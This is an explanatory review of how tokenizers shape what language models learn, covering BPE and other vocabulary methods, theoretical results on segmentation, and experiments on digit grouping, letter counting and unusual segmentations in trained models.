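# Tokenization as a source of inductive bias in language models, and how pre-training comparisons test it

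## How text becomes tokens, and what it means for that to bias a model

A language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. To write, it picks a piece, appends it and computes again. In nearly all large language models, the pieces are tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The tokenizer, which consists of a vocabulary and rules for using it, converts input text into tokens and output tokens back into text. Developers choose a tokenizer before they train the model, and Meister (2026) observes in *TokEval* that they rarely revisit the choice. Some reuse an existing tokenizer, as Meta did with OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer for its OPT models (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026, *TokSuite*).

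Researchers now ask whether the choice of tokenizer affects what a model learns. Two models with the same architecture and training text could learn to handle arithmetic differently because one receives 1234567 as seven tokens and the other as three. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that tokenization is a core modelling decision that developers wrongly treat as preprocessing.

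### What a model predicts

The task in its pure form has nothing to do with tokens. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, describe it as learning a probability for every string of characters. That probability is a product of smaller ones, each for the next character given the characters before it. For a text of three letters:

p("cat") = p(c) × p(a | c) × p(t | ca) × p(end | cat)

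The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. A model could process text this way, but the sequences would be long. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, ran the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 over 50,000 samples of English web text and measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. A model that predicted single bytes would therefore need almost five steps for every step of a token-based model, and correspondingly more computation.

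Whole-word vocabularies have the opposite fault, because they have no unit for any word outside them. The neural translation systems of 2015 typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem. German illustrates it because speakers freely form compounds such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage water treatment plant). Among 100 rare words from their German training text, the researchers counted 56 compounds and 21 names, and they judged that a translator could render most of the words piece by piece. Using parts of words was a compromise that kept sequences short for common text and could still spell out everything else.

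After cutting a text into tokens, the tokenizer replaces each token with a number, the token's place in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a list of learned values, and from then on the input no longer includes the spelling. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, illustrates this with several ways to cut "Hello World" under one vocabulary. Hell / o / World becomes 13586, 137, 255, and H / ello / World becomes 320, 7363, 255. A translation model therefore receives two different inputs for the same text and has to learn any connection between them.

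### Building a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair. In their toy example, the corpus contains only *low* (5 times), *lower* (2), *newest* (6) and *widest* (3). BPE splits each word into characters, marks the end of the word with "·", and counts the adjacent pairs. The pair e–s occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. The pairs s–t and t–· also occur nine times, w–e occurs eight times, and l–o and o–w occur seven times each. When pairs tie, the published code picks the one it counted first.

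| Merge | Pair joined | Count | *newest* | *lower* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | n e w e s t · | l o w e r · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t · | l o w e r · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est · | l o w e r · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est· | l o w e r · |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | n e w est· | lo w e r · |

Four merges enlarge the vocabulary from 11 symbols to 15 and shrink the corpus from 95 tokens to 61. A fifth merge joins lo and w. To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them, so *lowest*, which was not in the corpus, becomes low / est·. This split matches the word's stem and suffix, although the method uses only counts and no grammar. After the same five merges, *lower* is still split into low / e / r / · because the comparative ending occurred only twice in the corpus, while the superlative ending was frequent enough to get its own token. Real vocabularies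 are built the same way from gigabytes of text and often have more than 100,000 entries.

Unlike BPE, Kudo's UnigramLM builds its vocabulary by removing tokens. It starts with far more candidates than it needs and gives each a probability. It assumes for simplicity that tokens occur independently, so the probability of a segmentation (one way of cutting a string into tokens) is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It then estimates how much worse the model would fit the whole corpus without each candidate, discards the least useful fifth or so, and repeats until the vocabulary is small enough. It never discards single characters. UnigramLM can rank many segmentations of a string, whereas BPE produces only one, and Kudo used this to train translation models on randomly varied segmentations. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of the field, describes a later method that varies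 BPE's segmentations by skipping merges at random.

Byte-level input does without a learned vocabulary altogether. The units are the 256 possible bytes plus a few special symbols; ByT5, a Google model of this type, has 259 entries. No text is ever unknown to such a model, though the sequences are long. Bytes are not a neutral choice either. A Chinese character usually takes three of them and an emoji four, so the units match letters in English and fragments of characters in Chinese. (Many BPE tokenizers also start from bytes instead of characters, but they go on to merge them.)

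Before forming any of these vocabularies, most tokenizers apply pretokenization, a set of fixed rules that split text at spaces, punctuation, digits and similar places. Tokens cannot cross these splits, so the rules limit which tokens can form, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes. Under the usual split at spaces, "New York" can never be one token, however common it is. GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, a multilingual model, leave it whole. Many of these rules follow English writing conventions, and *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) warns that they can harm the tokenization of other languages.

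### Three ways to cut a number

The large effect a pretokenization rule can have is easiest to see with numbers. Three schemes are relevant below, and the difference between the last two is clearest when two numbers are compared.

| Scheme | 1234567 | 12345678 |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 / 8 |
| Left-to-right in threes | 123 / 456 / 7 | 123 / 456 / 78 |
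| Right-to-left in threes | 1 / 234 / 567 | 12 / 345 / 678 |

Right-to-left grouping splits numbers where English writers put commas, so the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on. With left-to-right grouping, a token's place value depends on the length of the number. The token 123 stands for 123 ten-thousands in the first number and 123 hundred-thousands in the second, and adding a digit to the end changes the value of every group before it. But a right-to-left tokenizer has to find the end of a number before it can make the first split, so the first token already gives some information about the length of what follows.

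Left-to-right grouping is still common, probably because a simple rule produces it. Taking runs of one to three digits from the start of the text splits 1234567 into 123 / 456 / 7, an example given in *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o has such a rule. So does the model in the technical report *Motif 3* (August 2026), whose tokenizer has a second training stage that lets tokens span several words but leaves the digit rule unchanged. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists Google's PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral among the models that used single digits. It also lists several models, including GPT-3, that had no digit rule and left everything to BPE. The results were haphazard, with a token for 710, for instance, but none for 711.

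### Inductive bias, with blocks and with tokens

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. A standard example, from Gordon and desJardins (1995), *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, is a learner that has to work out which blocks are stable on a table. It is shown a small blue cube, which stays put, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. The learner needs some bias to make any prediction about that sphere.

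A fixed preprocessing step can act as an inductive bias even though it learns nothing itself. Gordon and desJardins count the choice of features among the sources of bias. If a camera system records only the size and colour of each block, a learner using its output cannot learn the rule "cubes are stable", however many examples it is trained on.

Unlike the camera, tokenization normally discards nothing, and joining the tokens restores the text exactly. It is closer to what *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls a soft inductive bias, a preference among solutions that rules none of them out. The paper's example is curve fitting. One way to get smooth curves is to allow only simple polynomials. A soft bias instead allows complicated ones but penalizes complexity, so the result can still be a wiggly curve if the data support it strongly enough. With tokens, the preference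 comes from what the model can reuse. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", whatever the model has learned about "dog" carries over to the plural, provided it can combine the two parts. If "dogs" is a single token, the model can still learn that it means more than one dog, but it has to learn how two separate vocabulary entries are related from the way people use them.

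"Bias" is a neutral term here. Meister, for example, describes tokens larger than characters but smaller than words as a useful inductive bias. Lesci and colleagues define a narrower and more measurable notion, tokenization bias, as the effect of some property of the tokenizer on a model's ability to predict a string of characters. Suppose one model trains with "hello" as a single token, and an otherwise identical model trains with it split into "he" and "llo". Any difference in the probability they assign to the characters "hello" is tokenization bias. This makes the idea testable, but a change in a word's probability doesn't by itself show a change in how the model reasons.

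### What it would mean for the effect to last

Data can override a soft bias. Once the learner has watched a small blue sphere roll off the table, its early preference for colour no longer matters. Language models train on a great deal of text, so the tokenizer's influence might disappear in the same way, or it might persist. Researchers mean at least three different things when they say that an effect persists.

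One test of a tokenizer's bias is whether its effect lasts through further training. If the gap between two models with different tokenizers closes as they continue to train, that suggests the tokenizer changed how fast they learned and little else. A gap that remains is harder to interpret, because it might have closed if training had continued.

Whether an effect persists in larger models is a separate question, and perhaps the more pressing one for anyone building a commercial model. Controlled comparisons are expensive, so researchers run them on small models. Altıntaş and colleagues use models with about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meister uses models with 1.27 billion. An effect at that size may shrink in a model a hundred times larger. Larger models usually also train on more text, so the effects of size and longer training are hard to separate.

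The effect might also persist when the segmentation changes after the model has learned. Researchers can make this change when they test the model. A tokenizer always cuts a given string in one way, its canonical segmentation, but the vocabulary normally allows many others. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses the term tokenization invariance for when a model gives roughly the same output for any two token sequences that spell the same text. If the output does change, the result is somewhat ambiguous, because the unusual segmentation is also unfamiliar to the model. Researchers can also make the change partway through training. Gigant and colleagues gave byte-level models marks showing where token boundaries would fall, removed the marks after 50,000 training steps, and continued training without them. Any advantage that remains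 must lie in what the model has learned, because the marks are no longer in its input.

### The call for pre-training comparisons

*Tokenization counts*, published by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse in February 2024, tested how digit grouping affects arithmetic in OpenAI models that were already trained. Such tests cannot show what a model would have learned with a different tokenizer, so Singh and Strouse hoped that developers would carry out "careful pre-training ablations with varying tokenization schemes", especially for numerical reasoning. In a pre-training ablation, developers train models from scratch that differ in one choice, to see its effect.

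They also described an ideal version, the "gold experiment", which would train the same architecture on the same dataset and vary only how the tokenizer splits numbers. They considered it too expensive for academic groups. Even with enough funding, they saw no clear way to make the comparison fair. Tokens of up to three digits hold more text than single-digit tokens, so two training runs with equal numbers of tokens would cover different amounts of data.

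## Theory: why segmentation should not matter to a perfect model, and why it matters to a real one

The claim that a tokenizer harms a model's reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Cutting the same text differently gives the model a different learning problem.
2. Training, which is always finite, does not remove the difference.
3. The difference affects reasoning tasks and not just the probabilities of particular words.
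4. Some other way of cutting the text would have done better.

If only the last premise fails, the tokenizer still biases the model, but nobody has a reason to replace it.

Segmentation provably changes the learning problem. For two extreme cases, a model that has learned everything and a model that has learned nothing, theory also gives an exact answer to whether training removes the difference. Merging characters provably makes some counting tasks harder and some artificial languages easier to learn. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of this carries over to a large model trained on ordinary text.

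### From tokens back to strings

To compare two tokenizers, researchers need a quantity that both models share. Token probabilities will not do, because the tokens differ, so they compare the probabilities of strings. Suppose a vocabulary contains t, h, e, th and he. It can spell "the" in three ways, and the probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

p("the") = p(th, e) + p(t, he) + p(t, h, e)

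Each term is a product of next-token probabilities, like the letter-by-letter product for "cat" above. If the tokenizer always cuts "the" into th / e, the training text contains only that split. The model still gives the other two splits a little probability, because its output function never returns exactly zero. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundations of Tokenization*, call this spurious ambiguity because it comes from the model, not the language.

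The sum can have very many terms. If a vocabulary allowed a cut or a join at each of the 19 gaps in a 20-letter string, the string would have 524,288 segmentations. Researchers therefore often count only the canonical one. According to work that Gastaldi and colleagues cite, leaving out the others matters mostly for text very unlike the training data.

### A perfect model and an untrained one

Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model has no tokenization bias. Their proof starts from the fact that a tokenizer turns each string into exactly one token sequence. A perfect model gives that sequence the true probability of the string and gives every other spelling zero, so only one term of the sum remains. The true probability of "hello" in a given context does not depend on anyone's tokenizer. Two perfect models with different tokenizers must therefore agree on it, whether their vocabularies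 have 32,000 entries or 256. (The proof assumes that the context does not end in the middle of a token, which causes a separate problem.)

Gastaldi and colleagues prove a related result about learning. If a training method converges to the true distribution over token sequences as the data grow, it also converges to the true distribution over text, provided that encoding and then decoding the text leaves that distribution unchanged. Lossless tokenizers always meet this condition. A tokenizer that lowercases all text does not, because "Polish" and "polish" become the same tokens and no amount of training can recover the difference. Like the theorem about perfect models, this result describes where learning would end up with unlimited data, so it does not show how close a particular training run gets to the true distribution.

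At the other extreme, Lesci and colleagues consider an untrained model that gives every token the same probability. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and "hello" is one of them, its probability is 1/32,000. If "hello" is not in the vocabulary and the tokenizer splits it into he / llo, the model multiplies 1/32,000 by itself and gets about one in a billion, which makes the string roughly 32,000 times less likely. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use for such comparisons, the gap is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, here 10.4. This is approximately the minimum gap, because a string without its own token needs at least two. A string that needs three has a gap of 20.7.

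A tokenizer fitted to text can give a language model useful information before the model is trained. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrated this with bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text (lower is better). Among untrained models with BPE tokenizers, the score on English web text was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. BPE gives frequent strings their own tokens, so even a model that assigns every token equal probability favours common text. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of equal length gives no such advantage, and its untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

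The head start did not help the models answer questions. Schaeffer and Koyejo also scored their untrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. As the vocabulary changed, bits per byte on the answer letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00, but accuracy stayed at 22.95%. Tokenization can thus greatly change the probability of a string without changing which answer a model picks, so the premise about reasoning needs separate evidence.

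### A limited view of the text

Real models are imperfect in several ways, and a limited context window is enough by itself to make segmentation matter. The context window is the stretch of preceding text that a model can use. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) studies predictors that are ideal apart from this limit, so neither poor training nor too few parameters can explain their errors.

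Their example is a language with four letters, a, b, c and d, rewritten in bits as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a predictor can see only the last three bits, and they are 101. The last two bits may spell b, in which case the next bit starts a new letter. Or the first two may spell c, in which case the final 1 starts another letter, which must be c or d. The correct predictions for these two cases can differ, but the predictor cannot tell the cases apart, so it has to make the same prediction in both. Rewriting the letters as bits loses no information, but it can raise the lowest loss that any predictor with this window can reach.

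Fesharaki and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why byte-level models have lagged behind token-based ones. The effect is probably weaker for real bytes than for the bits in the example. The standard text encoding marks which bytes begin a character, and a window of several thousand bytes contains many spaces that show where words begin.

A more straightforward advantage of larger units is that the same number of them covers more text. In one of the paper's experiments, each symbol depended on the 12 before it. A transformer (the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models) needed a window of 12 when it read single symbols, but a window of four tokens was enough to approach the lowest possible loss if the vocabulary was large. With real tokenizers, a window of 128 tokens of Wikipedia text reliably covered three to five times that many characters. The theorems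 show what a predictor could achieve with such a window, but not that a transformer would learn to achieve it.

### How tokens can make a pattern easier to learn

Transformers sometimes learn a pattern with tokenization that they miss without it. In *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov sources, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. This number is called the order. One source of order two produced zeros and ones, and each symbol differed from the symbol two places earlier with probability 0.8.

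A model that has learned this rule needs an average of 0.72 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a model that has learned only that zeros and ones are equally common. Without tokenization, the transformers never got below 1 bit at any number of layers or embedding size the researchers tried. With a BPE vocabulary of just 10 tokens, the loss came close to 0.72, even in models with up to 70 times fewer parameters.

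The models with tokens had not learned to look back at earlier symbols either. Given a long test sequence, one of them predicted nearly the same next-token probabilities at almost every position. It had learned how common each token was and largely ignored the context. This works because the tokens already contain much of the pattern.

A source of order one makes the calculation easy. Let each symbol differ from the one just before it with probability 0.8, and let the tokenizer cut the sequence into pairs. The tokens 01 and 10 then each make up 40% of the total, and 00 and 11 each make up 10%. A model that knows only these frequencies needs 0.86 bits per symbol. It captures the dependence inside each pair and misses the dependence between one pair and the next. With blocks of r symbols, fewer of the dependences fall between blocks:

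loss = 0.72 + (1 − 0.72) / r

Blocks of four give 0.79 bits and blocks of eight give 0.76. But the vocabulary doubles with each symbol added to a block, so blocks of eight need 256 tokens.

A vocabulary learned from data can be far smaller than one made of fixed blocks, because its entries are strings that actually occur. For a source that repeats its previous symbol 999 times in 1,000, fixed blocks would need a vocabulary of about 10²⁶ entries to get within a factor of two of the lowest possible loss. The main theorem of Rajaraman and colleagues implies that a suitable learned vocabulary needs only about a million. They prove this for a tokenizer based on LZW, a classic compression method. Their guarantee for BPE is weaker. It applies to a modified version that learns each token from a fresh piece of the data and gets to within roughly twice the lowest loss.

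Ordinary BPE can fail on an unlucky training text. The researchers constructed a text from long stretches of 0101… and 1010…, in which 0000 and 1111 never appear. BPE keeps merging until very long tokens cover the whole text. But new sequences from the same source often contain 0000 and 1111, and the tokenizer has to fall back on single symbols. Such a training text is very improbable, but a proof for ordinary BPE would have to handle all such cases.

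These results support tokenization, but only narrowly. The proofs assume that every symbol has at least some minimum chance of following every other, but in English z hardly ever follows q. The results concern prediction loss on artificial sequences, not factual recall or arithmetic. They also compare tokens with characters in models that ignore context, whereas large language models use it. Rajaraman and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which transformers without tokens learned this kind of source once their context window was made very short. The failure without tokens therefore came from how training went rather than from a limit on what a transformer can represent.

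Later in 2024, some of the same researchers found that longer training also helps. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers without tokenization on randomly generated Markov sources. Given enough training, a two-layer model learned sources of up to order four, and a three-layer model learned sources of up to order eight, the highest they tried. These sources differ from the one in the earlier experiment, so the two findings do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest that tokenization may often speed up the learning of such patterns without being necessary for it.

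### Counting letters

The theoretical case against merging characters is clearest for tasks that involve single letters. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two token IDs, which don't show the spelling. To count the r's without first spelling the word out, the model must know that "straw" contains one and "berry" two, and add them. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, call such knowledge token awareness. The model has to learn it indirectly, for instance from passages that spell words out. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an alphabet of 26 letters, it would have to learn 2.6 million letter counts, many of them for rare tokens. It needs none of these counts if every letter is its own token. Merging therefore makes the task harder to learn, but not impossible.

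Transformers have limits in counting even when the items to count are whole tokens. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analysed the task of counting how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. For a a b b a c c d a, the answer is four. A transformer looks up a list of learned values for each token, and the fixed length of this list is called the embedding width. If the width is at least as large as the vocabulary, each token in the vocabulary can have its own position in the list. A single layer can then average the lists to get each token's share of the sequence, and calculate the count from that share.

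If there are more tokens than positions, the lists overlap and the counts of different tokens interfere with each other. Once the vocabulary is at least twice the width, the worst-case error of this method grows at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length. Another method works with a narrower width, but part of the network must grow in proportion to the sequence length. Large language models typically have widths in the thousands and vocabularies of 100,000 or more, so they are well inside the range where counting is difficult. When Yehudai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini and Gemma models, accuracy was high for sequences with only two different symbols and fell as the number of different symbols increased.

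This argument is about large vocabularies and doesn't establish that letters are the best unit for reasoning in general. Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they hold that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot learn to count reliably in a single pass because counting takes one step per item. The one-layer method above counts all the items at once. Counting is still hard to learn and to do precisely, and the difficulty grows with the vocabulary and the length of the input.

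Models no longer have to answer in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can first spell the word, which undoes the merging by making each letter a separate token, and then keep a running count. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to count the letter a in random strings of a's and b's. The letters were either run together, so that the tokenizer merged them, or separated by quotation marks and commas. The table gives the share of correct answers, with 1,000 strings for each condition.

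| Length of string | Merged, answer only | Merged, written steps | Separated, answer only | Separated, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On longer strings, separating the letters made little difference unless the model also wrote out its steps. Writing out steps lowered accuracy on longer strings whose letters were merged into tokens, probably because the model has to spell the tokens correctly before it can count, and GPT-4o mini did not do this reliably. This result comes from one old, small model with particular prompts, and a model that spells its tokens well would not have this problem.

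Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* that the written steps consist of tokens too, so a vocabulary without the right units could leave a model unable to express an intermediate result. This seems unlikely to be a hard limit in practice, because nearly all vocabularies include single characters or bytes, which let a model write a number digit by digit. Whether it learns to do so when a task calls for it depends on its training.

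### What the theorems leave open

A perfect model has no gap for a missing token, but no theorem describes how the gap changes during training, or even guarantees that it shrinks steadily. In the models that Lesci and colleagues trained, it fell sharply at first and then slowly grew again. Larger models and longer training might close it, but the proofs don't show how quickly.

The direction of the effect is just as uncertain. Longer tokens make local patterns easier to learn and fit more text into the context window, while single characters make spelling and counting easier. In arithmetic, grouping digits shortens a sum, but the model then has to learn which digits each group contains. Gastaldi and colleagues say it is an open question whether tokenization gives language models a helpful inductive bias. Researchers have to test trained models to find out which effect is larger for a given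 task, and by how much.

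## Tests on finished models: changing the segmentation of the input

The easiest way to find out whether segmentation matters to a trained model is to segment its input differently and see whether the answers change. This requires no training and works even on commercial models whose developers publish neither weights nor data. Singh and Strouse tested digit grouping this way in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using mostly 2023 versions. Those models are long out of date, but later tests of digit grouping still start from this work.

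### Regrouping digits with commas

Because OpenAI's interface accepted text rather than tokens, Singh and Strouse used commas to control the segmentation. Both models used a tokenizer that split plain numbers into groups of three digits from the left and had no token containing both a digit and a comma. Writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 therefore forced the groups 8 / 302 / 080, with the commas as separate tokens.

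The test consisted of 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. Before each problem, the model received up to eight solved examples in the same format. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right when the numbers were written without commas and 97.8% when they were written with them. GPT-4 got 84.4% and 98.9%. Additional examples helped a little with numbers without commas (GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% with only one example), but a large gap remained.

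Commas might help for reasons other than grouping. People often write long numbers with commas, so the format could be more familiar to the model. Singh and Strouse therefore replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash, as in 8#302#080, and accuracy hardly changed. Commas also add tokens, and a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the gain might come from the extra computation. To test this, they put separators between left-to-right groups, as in 830,208,0, which has the same number of tokens as 8,302,080. They also added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change matched the accuracy of right-to-left grouping, and the misplaced separators often lowered accuracy.

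### Why the fourth digit went wrong

One of their additions shows what the grouping does to a sum.

| Grouping | 8302080 | 3529456 | Answer: 11831536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 830 / 208 / 0 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 118 / 315 / 36 |
| Right-to-left | 8 / 302 / 080 | 3 / 529 / 456 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

With right-to-left grouping, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same position, plus any carry: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. With left-to-right grouping, the first groups add up to 1182, and a carry from the middle groups makes it 1183. Four digits do not fit into one token, so the answer's first token is 118, and the 3 becomes the first digit of the second token, followed by two digits from the middle groups. This happens whenever the answer has more digits than either of the numbers added.

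GPT-3.5 made its errors at this point. Singh and Strouse generated a larger set of 1,300 problems. On the 400 whose answer was longer than both addends, accuracy with plain numbers was 8.25%. Apart from two malformed answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the second token, measured from the probabilities it gave to possible tokens, was 2.07, compared with 2.30 for a blind guess among ten digits. Its uncertainty was about the same when the answer was correct, so the few correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

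On the other 900 problems, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors with plain numbers, even though the two addends in 600 of them had different lengths, so their left-to-right groups did not line up. It failed when the answer lined up with neither addend. The number of carries, which makes a sum harder for people, had no clear effect on accuracy.

GPT-3.5 could also convert one grouping of digits into the other itself, but it had to write the conversion out. When the solved examples restated each addition problem with commas before answering it, GPT-3.5 did the same, and its accuracy was nearly as high as when the problem already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped much less.

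### Model versions and the guess about scale

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on five other OpenAI models. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 showed as large a gap as the original. The gap was smaller in the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and much smaller in the June 2023 version. It widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be smaller than GPT-4. They guessed that training at larger scale lets a model override the tokenizer's bias.

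The comparison is only weak evidence that scale shrinks the gap. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of any of these models, and they also differed in their training. The improvement between March and June came from an update to GPT-4 that probably didn't change its size, so something other than scale can also shrink the gap.

### Segmentations that a model has never seen

With open models, researchers can change the tokens without changing the text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, on 20 benchmarks ranging from general knowledge to mathematics. All three models were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further after pre-training to respond to requests. In one condition, the researchers randomly split the normal tokens into smaller ones. In the other, they split all the text into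 single characters. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Results on individual benchmarks vary widely around these averages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, splitting the input into single characters lowered Qwen's score from 87.3% to 78.8% and OLMo's from 73.9% to 38.1%. The averages also somewhat overstate how well the models cope, because about half of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a model that understood nothing would still get about half of two-option questions right.

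Even so, these models could use other segmentations of a string after training on only one. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation. When a word is split into single characters, the model internally rebuilds something like its usual representation of the whole word, and its answers depend on that rebuilt representation.

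Most of the ability to respond sensibly to oddly split text appears with instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues gave base models, which have had only pre-training, a request split into individual characters and got replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". The base version of Llama 3.1 still recognized the words. It correctly repeated oddly split words 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the tuned version. Both versions were close to chance at telling an oddly split word from a misspelled one. The researchers concluded that models treat unusual segmentation like bad spelling. A base model continues the text in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently however badly the request is written.

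*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its training and found a similar pattern. The model's success on programming problems with unusually segmented prompts rose gradually during pre-training and jumped with instruction tuning. Inside the model, the differences between two segmentations of the same prompt shrank in nearly all layers but never disappeared. The finished model could solve some problems only when the researchers segmented the prompt in an unusual way.

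English is a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* repeated the test in 27 languages. With random segmentation, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.8% of its normal score, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose text the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. A short round of extra training on varied segmentations reduced the losses, even in other languages when the training text was all English.

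### When an unfamiliar segmentation helps

Zheng and colleagues' most direct evidence on inductive bias comes from cases where an unusual segmentation did better than the normal one. Llama 3.1 normally groups digits from the left. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, it got 36.5% right with that grouping and 70.2% with the same digits grouped from the right. This confirms Singh and Strouse's finding without its main weakness, because the text was identical in both conditions, with no commas added.

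Splitting the input into single characters helped Llama 3.1 on tasks where spelling matters. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting a letter in a word, and from 49.7% to 57.4% at writing a list of words whose initials spell a given acronym. The largest gain from single characters was in choosing the right description of program code, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. That task is closer to ordinary use than the others, and it is less obvious why characters should help.

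### Two studies that blame the tokenizer

Other researchers see the tokenizer as a cause of serious failures. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5% of the words in news articles, skipping very common words such as "the". They then told open models with 270 million to 30 billion parameters to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes wrote the original word again but with different tokens. HIV, for example, came back as H / IV. The researchers call these "phantom edits" and conclude that a model mistakes a new token sequence for a new word. Larger models were not reliably better.

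The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper suggests. In a closer analysis of Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one single token with another. Most of these were pairs such as "February" with and without a leading space, which are separate vocabulary entries. A bracket next to a word can change which of the two the tokenizer uses. A model that copied the word and dropped the brackets might therefore produce a phantom edit without mistaking anything for a new word.

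Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. The rate of phantom edits then fell to between 0% and 5%, and real replacements became more common. The researchers take this as a sign that the models could already do the task, but a model that cannot write the original word has to write something else, so the improvement does not explain the earlier failures.

*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), which also covers letter counting, reports larger effects. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort and reverse sequences while writing out its steps, and compared its results on strings with its results on lists of separate items.

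| Task (10–15 items) | Written as a string | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting digits | 7.9% | 33.0% |
| Sorting letters | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Reversing a random sequence | 8.6% | 38.1% |

As with commas, the list format changes the text along with the tokens. It also marks where each item begins and ends, which could help the model keep track of its position in a long sequence. Segmentation isn't the only influence on accuracy, either. Even when every letter was a separate token, GPT-4o mini was almost 15 percentage points more accurate at counting *b* than *a* in the longest strings. The researchers suspected that this was due to how often each letter appears in ordinary English, and they found a smaller advantage for *z* over *e*.

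### Digit grouping in the models of 2025

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) at Google have since looked for signs of digit grouping in much stronger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, they asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did so to calculate the sum.

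GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so only these lengths leave no short group at the end. The researchers used plain numbers in their normal segmentation, so unfamiliar input cannot explain the pattern.

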